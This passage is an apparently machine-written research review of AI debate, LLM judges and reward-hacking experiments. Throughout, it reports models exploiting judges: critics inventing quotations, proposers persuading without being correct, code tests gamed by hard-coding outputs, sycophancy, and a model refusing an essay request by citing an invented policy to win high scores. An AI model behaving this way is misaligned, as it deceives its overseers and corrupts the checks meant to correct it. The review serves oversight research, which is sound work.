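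The result therefore provides little evidence about which player exploits the referee in this game. The estimator had five updates for each of the prover's, roughly as the theory recommends, but an update ratio can't be tested on players that don't learn. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable before letting the prover compete against it. They didn't construct any arguments with hidden flaws, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

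### Players that might cooperate

All of these games rely on the two players competing. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic's early habit of conceding lowered its reward, and training largely removed the habit. Kenton and colleagues hope training will remove collusion in the same way. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues told debaters to collude on certain topics, the debaters agreed with each other less often on those topics than on others.

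These are mild tests, because the models were either following a prompt or had no reason to cooperate. A model that cared about something beyond the reward for the current debate might accept a loss as critic to protect its own answers as proposer. Constant-sum payoffs would not reveal this, because the two rewards add up to one whether or not the players are competing.

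## Debate tests without training, with model and human judges

Debate training is expensive, and because both players learn at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused a change. Researchers can avoid both problems by having already trained models debate with their weights fixed. In some studies, they also generate many versions of each argument and keep the ones that do best with the judge. Doing this for only one player strengthens the critic without changing the proposer, or the reverse.

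However, selection can only choose among arguments the model already writes. Keeping the best of n samples makes any behaviour at most n times as common. If a model impersonates the judge in one solution in 10,000, choosing the best of ten raises that to at most one in 1,000. By contrast, training made the same behaviour almost universal in DeepMind's runs without a critic. Selection also starts afresh on every question, so a trick that would work on all of them can't spread from one question to the next. These tests are therefore better at finding exploitation than at ruling it out.

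### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment used a method called nested best-of-N. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge reads every branch, which consists of a solution, a critique and any rebuttal, and assesses whether the solution is right. The branch's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

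Selection works backwards from the last speaker. In the version without rebuttals, the method first gives more weight to the critiques that leave each solution with the lowest scores, and averages the scores under those weights. It then gives more weight to the solutions with the highest averages. A player that draws n times from a pool of N candidates and keeps the best draw ends up with the candidate ranked r from the bottom with probability

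(r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>

The best of 50 solutions therefore has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The formula lets the researchers vary n for each player without generating new text.

An invented example shows what a stronger critic is supposed to do. Suppose a right solution scores 0.70 after one critique and 0.60 after another, while a wrong solution scores 0.95 after a vague critique and 0.45 after one that finds the bug. If the critic picks at random, the wrong solution averages 0.70 and the right one 0.65, so selection favours the wrong one. If the critic draws twice and keeps the more damaging result, it uses the lower-scoring critique three times out of four. The wrong solution then averages 0.575 and the right one 0.625, so selection favours the right one.

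The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions that the debater usually got wrong. The questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid-pattern puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the Lean language). Generating a full tree cost about $500 a question, so the method is expensive, though still cheaper than training.

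With no critic, selecting LiveCodeBench solutions by the judge's score raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Choosing among at most 20 samples was therefore enough for the proposer to exploit the judge. On ARC-AGI, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so whether this judge is exploitable depends heavily on the task.

Adding a critic with no selection countered the exploitation on LiveCodeBench and Lean, where win rates fell and accuracy rose. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean, even though the proposer won more often. The rebuttals on Lean must therefore have helped wrong proofs more than right ones. This may be because the judge can't run the proofs and has to trust the proposer's claim that a tactic works or a lemma exists.

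A proposer allowed to think for as long as the longest debate transcript still did worse on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI than it did with debate, so the extra text doesn't explain debate's gains on those two benchmarks. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

### A null result for stronger critics

Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. Arcadia Alignment calls this inconclusive, because heavier selection leaves fewer distinct critiques and makes the estimates noisier. A strong critic also adds little until the proposer has learned to beat a weak one, and the proposer may not have done so.

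The effect of selection varied between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selection helped because stronger critics could work out a numerical counterexample. On another question, even the best critics couldn't find one, and selection lowered accuracy.

One of the published counterexamples gives the wrong answer. The program being judged used a guessed formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique failed to find a case where the formula breaks down, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. A stronger critique claimed that for two arms of length one the formula gives 6 and the true answer is 4, and the score fell to zero. The true answer is 5. The first move reaches one end and the second returns to the centre. The expected number of further moves, E, satisfies E = ½ × 1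 + ½ × (2 + E), which gives E = 3. The formula does fail, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a figure it evidently hadn't checked. The same critic could probably have made the judge reject a correct program by stating a wrong answer just as confidently.

Extra critiques can average out noise in the judge's score or supply a more damaging attack, and one of the researchers separated these two effects in a follow-up comment. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging attack had very little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of a critic in these tests may therefore come from having the judge look at a solution many times from different angles, which doesn't require an opponent.

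### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate helps a judge label answers correctly. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. Their critic could agree with the proposer if it found the answer correct.

They measured success with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". A verdict's F1 score combines how often the judge is correct when giving that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve it receive it. The last two columns of the table compare a judge that reads only the answer with one that also reads the critic's opening. As before, A and F are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. All changes are in percentage points.

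| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Change in A | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

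In the top three pairings, the critic widened A − F by 25 to 37 points. In the payoff model, A − F is what a proposer gains by being right, so these critics would have made honest work much more rewarding. In the bottom two pairings, A − F changed by at most four points.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the bottom two pairings it was no better. The judge also has to check what the critic says. In the top three pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the correct verdicts it gave after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two,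 the experiment can't show which matters more.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* also raises some doubt about how much the successful judges checked. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fell on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping. Such a judge does well as long as the critic is honest, but a critic rewarded for every rejection could easily exploit it.

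A commenter on the post objected that because the critic is free to agree, the setup is a scaffolded grader rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that their game isn't adversarial. The results therefore show how much an honest critic helps a judge, but not whether a critic would stay honest if its reward depended on winning.

The post's later maths results contain clearer evidence of exploitation, this time by the proposer. In all three maths pairings, letting the proposer defend its answer (consultancy) lowered the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points compared with showing the answer alone, although nobody had trained these proposers to persuade a judge. This drop also makes consultancy an easier baseline for debate to beat. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success on maths because debate scored 74.6 and consultancy 68.2, but the judge scored 75.0 when it read only the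 answer.

The critic helps less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on the code problems with the 122B model, the gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because scores under consultancy rose from 69 to 81 while scores under debate barely changed.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Debate's supporters rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it and so not be lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of belief directly. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed the same when the question was reworded, and had the models debate both sides with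 Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models won more often when they argued for the side that matched their stated beliefs. This supports the claim, but the judge's bias could also explain it. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of which debater argued for it, so it probably favored particular answers. If those answers tended to match the debaters' beliefs, as they might after similar training, the debaters would win more often on the side they believed without arguing it any better. In fact, a second model that compared individual arguments without being shown the debaters' beliefs rated the ones written against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

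In the same experiment, when the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in every match-up but one. Since these questions have no correct answers, this shows an advantage in persuasion, which a dishonest critic would need.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a method called disagreement resolution. They used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate.

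Debate also did worse than a simpler baseline in which the judge read an argument from each model, written without seeing the other's. That baseline reached 57.0% and beat debate in eight of the twelve conditions, so letting the models attack each other usually made these judges do worse. With stronger judges the ranking reversed, and debate scored about three points higher than disagreement resolution.

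These results count against debate, but they are only weak evidence for disagreement resolution. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time, so it did very little judging. Always choosing the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly better than the protocol. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest. If training rewarded both models for an answer that the judge accepted, they could do well by agreeing on something plausible.

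### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with people used long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Short debates didn't help the judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They hired half of New York University's debate team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Their judges did better with two debaters than with one consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

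Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Recchia and colleagues report that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became stronger. The talk cautions that in the consultant result, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time and was unusually easy to exploit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found much weaker effects when there was no hidden text to quote. Some of debate's early success therefore came from retrieving evidence, which a judge can use more easily than a disputed chain of reasoning.

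More recent studies test whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3. The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants across five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant.

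The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less reliable than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 9 points between their final scores about a quarter of the time. A separate group that read debates before discussing them also improved, from 52% to 63%, but that change was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

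On the same questions, reading the debates helped some model judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew many of the facts and had little to learn. That doesn't explain Gemma's large drop. A better explanation is that Gemma was too weak to evaluate the arguments.

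These experiments show how people respond to arguments that current models write when asked. None of them trained a debater against human judges, so they are a much milder test than facing a debater that has learned in training to exploit human weaknesses.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic was no better than having no critic, but in Arcadia Alignment's tests a critic that was only prompted provided almost all the benefit.

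The amount of optimisation most likely explains the difference. A proposer in training can learn a frozen critic's blind spots over thousands of problems, while choosing from at most 20 samples applies very little optimisation. In a few of Arcadia Alignment's tests, accuracy began to fall at the heaviest selection, which may be the start of the same process.

The critics may also have differed from the start. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbids the critic to concede, whereas DeepMind's critic often conceded early on and had to learn not to. A prompt like Arcadia's may give a critic much of what it would otherwise learn in training. It is also possible, given Elasky and colleagues' results, that DeepMind's frozen critics were no better than the judge at spotting errors and so had nothing useful to tell it.

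These explanations predict different results for a training run with a frozen critic. If the proposer learns to get past the critic, A − F should start large and then shrink. If the critic never helped, A − F should start no larger than it does without a critic.

### Whether rebuttals help

The evidence on rebuttals is even more mixed. In DeepMind's training runs, rebuttals helped a weakened judge and made no difference to the standard one. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, they helped on two tasks and hurt on a third. When Elasky and colleagues removed rebuttals, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same in the three successful pairings.

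Judge strength can't be the whole explanation. If weak judges needed rebuttals, rebuttals should have helped Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge that Elasky and colleagues used. But its macro-F1 on mathematics was 57.5 with rebuttals and 62.5 without them. Letting Arcadia Alignment's judge reason before its verdict also changed little, except that accuracy rose when there was no critic.

Differences in the critic's goal fit the results better. DeepMind's critic was rewarded for rejections and learned to invent quotations, and Arcadia Alignment's was told to attack every solution, right or wrong. Both would have produced plenty of false objections for a rebuttal to correct. The critic in the tests by Elasky and colleagues could agree with a right answer, which left the proposer with much less to rebut.

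The speaking order also differed. The proposer had the last word in the other two experiments, but in the tests by Elasky and colleagues both players wrote each rebuttal at the same time, and the judge always read the critic's second. Lean is still an exception, because its critic was also told to attack and its proposer also spoke last, yet rebuttals did harm. The task seems to matter most there, because hearing more claims doesn't help a judge that can't check either side's.

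A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the effect of the critic's aims from that of speaking order. Elasky and colleagues could rerun their debates with a critic that must always attack, once with simultaneous rebuttals and once with the proposer speaking last. If the critic's aims matter rather than the speaking order, rebuttals should help in both versions.

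## Experiments that change the referee

If a referee's weaknesses determine how players exploit it, replacing the referee should change what they learn. Several experiments from 2026 tried this. Most trained a single model with no opponent, so they provide more evidence about how a proposer exploits a judge than about how a critic does.

### A model that judges its own answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) made the player its own referee. The open-weight model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each grade-school maths question, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model has no opponent. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer with its reasoning switched off.

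After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while accuracy had stayed near 20%. A model that judges itself might have become more lenient, so Zhou also had the original, untrained judge score the wrong answers. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after one round, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted had also become shorter on average, which rules out the bias towards length that DeepMind's critic exploited.

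As a control, Zhou kept the data and the algorithm but rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy then moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The widening gap therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method. But the model learned very little maths even when it was rewarded only for correct answers, so persuading the judge was much easier to learn in this set-up.

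In the notation of the payoff model, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

r − p = (1 − p)F − p(1 − A)

which can never exceed 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore open a gap of up to 80 points, and this one reached 74. With reasoning switched on, the same model was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. That doesn't mean the judge had become reliable, because it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. There were just fewer of them. This is good evidence for the payoff model's prediction that proposers exploit judges more on hard problems.

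A stricter judge was exploited less. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers, it initially accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy grew less than Qwen's did. This is probably because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Before training, about 72% of the answers Qwen accepted were wrong. If Qwen had accepted only 13% of wrong answers, with everything else unchanged, that share would have been about 34%, so training would mostly have reinforced correct answers.

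However, starting with a strict judge is not a reliable safeguard. Of three Qwen judges that Zhou compared, the 8-billion-parameter one began as the strictest, accepting 44% of wrong answers, and ended as the most lenient, accepting 93%. Strictness also depends on which model wrote the answers. The Llama judge accepted 13% of its own wrong answers but 48% of Qwen's.

Adding judges gave only limited protection. Zhou tried a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from one trained Qwen model, and 65% on average over three training runs. When the panel supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The judges evidently share many weaknesses, so a majority vote or even a unanimous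 one can't eliminate them.

In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model as both player and judge, exploitation took hold in only three of five runs. The runs were identical except for their random seeds.

### Making the judge answer first

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the model's, and accept the model's answer only if the two matched, cut the false acceptance rate to 1.2%. Just telling the judge to solve the problem again and reject when uncertain left the rate at 72%. In a further version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy still didn't improve.

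Zhou concludes that the result depends on whether the judge commits to an answer independently, not on how capable it is. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems when it had to produce its own answer, whereas the player, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20%. The judge was effectively writing an answer key, so it hardly needed to assess the player's argument. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, against 256 for the judge that scored answers, so some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking.

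The remedy also failed where the judge couldn't do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges select the best of 16 candidate programs and compared how often the judge approved the selection with how often it passed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Debate is meant for judges weaker than the players, where this remedy is least useful. Such a judge would also reject many right answers because its own were wrong, and a critic could benefit from that.

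### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also reason more without solving the task outright. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The tasks were ordinary user requests, such as writing an essay, that have no answer key, so a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold standard". It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models against these judges, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

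With judges that didn't reason, the players' scores from their own judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, which looked like a success.

A Llama 3.1 8B model learned an elaborate trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that forbade exactly this request. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores.

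The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares responses, the Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two players did much worse, so not every exploit transfers. Still, several red-teaming studies rely on rescoring a trained model with a different judge as a check. This result and Zhou's panel of judges weaken that check, because different judges can make the same mistakes.

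A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training poorly predicted whether players would learn to exploit it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet only training against the smaller judge produced players that gpt-oss-120b kept rating highly. Giving the larger judge a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement to 89.7, but players still exploited it.

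More reasoning seemed to help. Judges trained to write about 43 tokens of reasoning were exploited more severely than those that wrote about 200, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results by gpt-oss-120b's standard. But reasoning judges that were not trained on that model's reasoning were exploited as usual. A likely explanation is that imitation passes on the larger model's blind spots along with its skill, so the large judge also misses the flaws that the small one misses. The experiment shows that the two judges came to reward the same outputs, and the outputs show that this agreement was partly a shared failure.

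### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge can score answers one at a time or choose the better of two. The evidence conflicts on which is safer. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes the same disagreement in earlier work on learned rewards. Comparisons improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality, but in Atari games neither method was consistently better.

The red-teaming system AdvGame normally has its judge compare two replies by the defender to the same prompt. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also describes a version in which the judge scores each reply separately and the algorithm treats the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. With Qwen2.5 7B, separate scoring raised attack success from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. The players' rewards still looked better with separate scoring, but the two reward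 curves came from different judges and aren't comparable. The researchers take the results as evidence that comparisons are harder to exploit, but they don't claim that this always holds.

In DeepMind's trial, which had no critic, the judge read two solutions to the same maths problem and chose the one it rated better. That solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. Kenton and colleagues hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. Instead, the model exploited this judge faster than one that scored solutions singly, even though both runs used the same number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues concluded that comparison trains a model more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, and that the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The run was preliminary, and they didn't study its transcripts in detail.

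Part of the conflict probably comes from differences between the tasks. A final answer in maths is right or wrong, so when two solutions are both right or both wrong, a judge that must pick a winner can only do so on style, clarity or persuasiveness. If 70% of solutions were right and each were independent of the others, this would happen in 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of pairs. It should happen more often in practice, because solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A judge that scored solutions separately could pass both or fail both, and training would then favour neither. In red-teaming, one reply is usually at least slightly safer or more helpful than the other, so the judge nearly always has a relevant difference to assess.

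The two experiments also measured different things. DeepMind could check its judge against correct answers, while AdvGame used GPT-4o to rate the finished defenders. A defender can get a poor rating without having exploited the judge used in training. Language models are often poor at giving consistent numerical scores, and the algorithm learns nothing from two replies that both receive an 8. Scoring replies separately might therefore have produced a weaker defender simply because the scores were noisier.

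Comparisons can also create new exploits. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with judges that compared pairs of answers, and the judge that didn't reason was again exploited. Against the reasoning judge, the Llama model learned to add invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the rival answer didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, and the model scored 86% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The model trained with single scores had reached 39%. AdvGame's runs may have been too short for such exploits to appear. They lasted at most 1,000 steps with 32 examples in each, while the single-score tricks increased sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps with 1,024 examples in each.

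Running both kinds of judging on the same maths problems would help settle the matter, especially if the researchers reported results separately for pairs with exactly one right answer. If the explanation above is correct, comparisons should do well on those pairs and cause most of their damage on the rest.

### Training a hacker and an auditor

Designers can keep the referee and add a second network to detect when a player is exploiting it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their referee was a reward model, a network trained on human rankings to score responses, and it stayed frozen throughout.

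In the first stage, a language model called the hacker looks for responses that score well by exploiting the reward model. A much smaller network, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability q that a response is genuine. The hacker's reward is

R + 0.5 log q

where R is the reward model's score, and a further penalty stops the hacker from drifting into unnatural text. The logarithm makes obvious exploits costly. A response that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses about 0.05, while one at 10% loses about 1.15.

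The auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. The genuine examples are responses that people preferred and that the researchers also checked against a task-specific measure. Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so the algorithm ranks them by (1 − C)G before treating them as exploits. G measures how far a response outscored the one people preferred. C measures whether the reward model's activations changed in the same direction as they do between a rejected response and a preferred one. A high-scoring response is more suspicious when C is low. For example, a response with G = 2 gets 1.8 if C is 0.1 but only 0.2 if C is 0.9.

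As in GANs, the two networks' training has to be balanced. For the first 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates. After that, it updates only when the hacker is getting past it. It also trains on a store of 1,000 past exploits that it failed to catch, so that the hacker can't succeed by returning to an old trick. The networks' relative learning speed affects how well the defence works, but speeding up the referee doesn't always help. Updating the auditor once for every three hacker updates, instead of every five, raised the rate at which the final model gamed coding tests from 18.4% to 24.1%. Updating it once for every ten raised the rate to 22.2%.

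In the second stage, the researchers freeze the auditor and train the model they want, multiplying each reward by q² or q³. The auditor gave genuine high-scoring responses an average q of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With q², a typical genuine response keeps about 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps about 4%. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three separate tasks. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

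| Training | Sycophancy, % | Helpfulness | Summary length, tokens | Code gaming, % | Hidden code tests passed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward model alone | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Reward model with auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

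The auditor removed most of the sycophancy and excess length that the reward model had encouraged, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Using the auditor worked better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits. It was less successful with code, where the model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before reward training.

The hacker can exploit the auditor in the first stage by design. The greater risk comes in the second stage, when the final model gets more reward by getting past an auditor that no longer learns. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor has already faced an opponent that tried harder to exploit it. KataGo gives reason to doubt this argument, because new attackers still beat it after repeated retraining against attackers. Training a new hacker against the finished auditor would be a fair test.

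The auditor's errors also leave room for exploitation. It misclassified 4% to 9% of responses in one set of high-scoring examples. But in the main evaluation, it ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit only 82% of the time on average. Error rates of 4% to 9% would imply a figure of at least 85%, so the high-scoring examples must have been easier to classify than those in the main evaluation.

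The auditor has less incentive than a debate critic to reject good responses. It trains on labelled examples and loses accuracy when it calls a genuine response an exploit, while a debate critic is rewarded for every rejection. But the auditor's genuine examples come from a dataset and its exploits come from the hacker, so it might learn to recognise the hacker's style instead of the exploits themselves. The final model's high helpfulness suggests that this wasn't a serious problem, because an auditor that flagged all model-written text as exploits would have suppressed good answers too.

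In a side result, the sycophancy rate of a hacker trained only to game coding tests rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. This supports the worry that in debate, a network rewarded for bluffing as a critic might also behave worse in its other roles.

### Claims that an outside check can settle

A critic can't gain by bluffing if something reliable checks each accusation. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a short biography and a critic names one fact in it that is probably wrong. An external validator then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the validator finds the fact wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. The game is constant-sum, like debate, but the validator checks a single claim instead of judging the whole answer. Challenging a fact in a correct biography earns the critic nothing unless the validator makes a mistake.

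The method depends on the fact that a text is free of errors only if its weakest claim is correct. If a critic always found that claim, checking it alone would be as informative as checking every claim. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, where FactScore is the share of stated facts that are correct.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks used in training |
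|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's main advantage over checking everything is that it used 5.7 times fewer checks. The difference in FactScore was small, and RLAC produced slightly fewer correct facts. On programming problems, the critic proposes a test case that the program may fail. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that ran all the available tests. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, and the other method ran about 7.9 million.

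Wu and colleagues also froze the critic. Biographies written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had a slightly higher FactScore with the frozen critic (0.825) than with the learning one (0.817). But with the frozen critic the model had learned to say less, and its correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas with the learning critic they rose to 21.6. By the end, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with 60% for the learning critic. The validator judged each of these facts properly, so the generator was exploiting the predictable critic rather than the referee. This fits DeepMind's finding that a frozen critic was no better than none.

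Training still depends on the validator's verdicts being accurate. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the FactScore fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Even a careful validator has gaps that a critic could learn to exploit, for example by challenging true details that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

### Verified citations without a benefit

A similar experiment in legal reasoning found that competition added nothing. Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, trained a student model to draft legal arguments while an adversary, a periodically updated copy of the student, attacked them. A verifier checked both sides' citations, so neither could win with an invented case. The student earned an extra reward if its argument survived the attack. The control run used comparable computing power and kept the other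 rewards, such as those for correct citations, but had no adversary or survival reward.

A separate judge model then compared arguments from the two systems with their sources hidden. The student trained with an adversary won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. In a follow-up with a stronger adversary, it won 32 and lost 32. An early test on 18 cases had suggested a 29% advantage in withstanding attacks, but the advantage disappeared when Kim enlarged the set to 29 cases, 28 of which were ties.

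These samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. With 28 wins in 57 decisive comparisons, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Kim found that the reward was also faulty. It measured survival by how far the student's citations overlapped with those in a reference answer, assuming that a good attack would target the same authorities. But a strong opposing lawyer cites different cases, which favour the other side. The adversary's rebuttals therefore had almost no effect on the reward, which instead measured how many reference citations the student included.

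Kim argues that the follow-up rules out a weak adversary as the explanation. If the follow-up kept the same reward, it can't, because strengthening the adversary makes little difference when its attacks barely affect the reward. The experiment is better evidence that a survival reward can stop measuring survival than that competition doesn't help.

The results of RLAC and the legal study also conflict less than they appear to. In RLAC, a method with no adversary came close to the same accuracy by checking everything, so the critic mostly helped by choosing what to check. The legal verifier could establish that a cited case was real, but not whether it defeated the student's argument, which was the question in dispute. An outside check removes the incentive to bluff only for claims that it can settle. It could have caught some of the bluffs in DeepMind's debates. A short program could have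 compared the critic's quotations with the proposer's text and penalised the critic for each invented one, without determining whether the solution was right.
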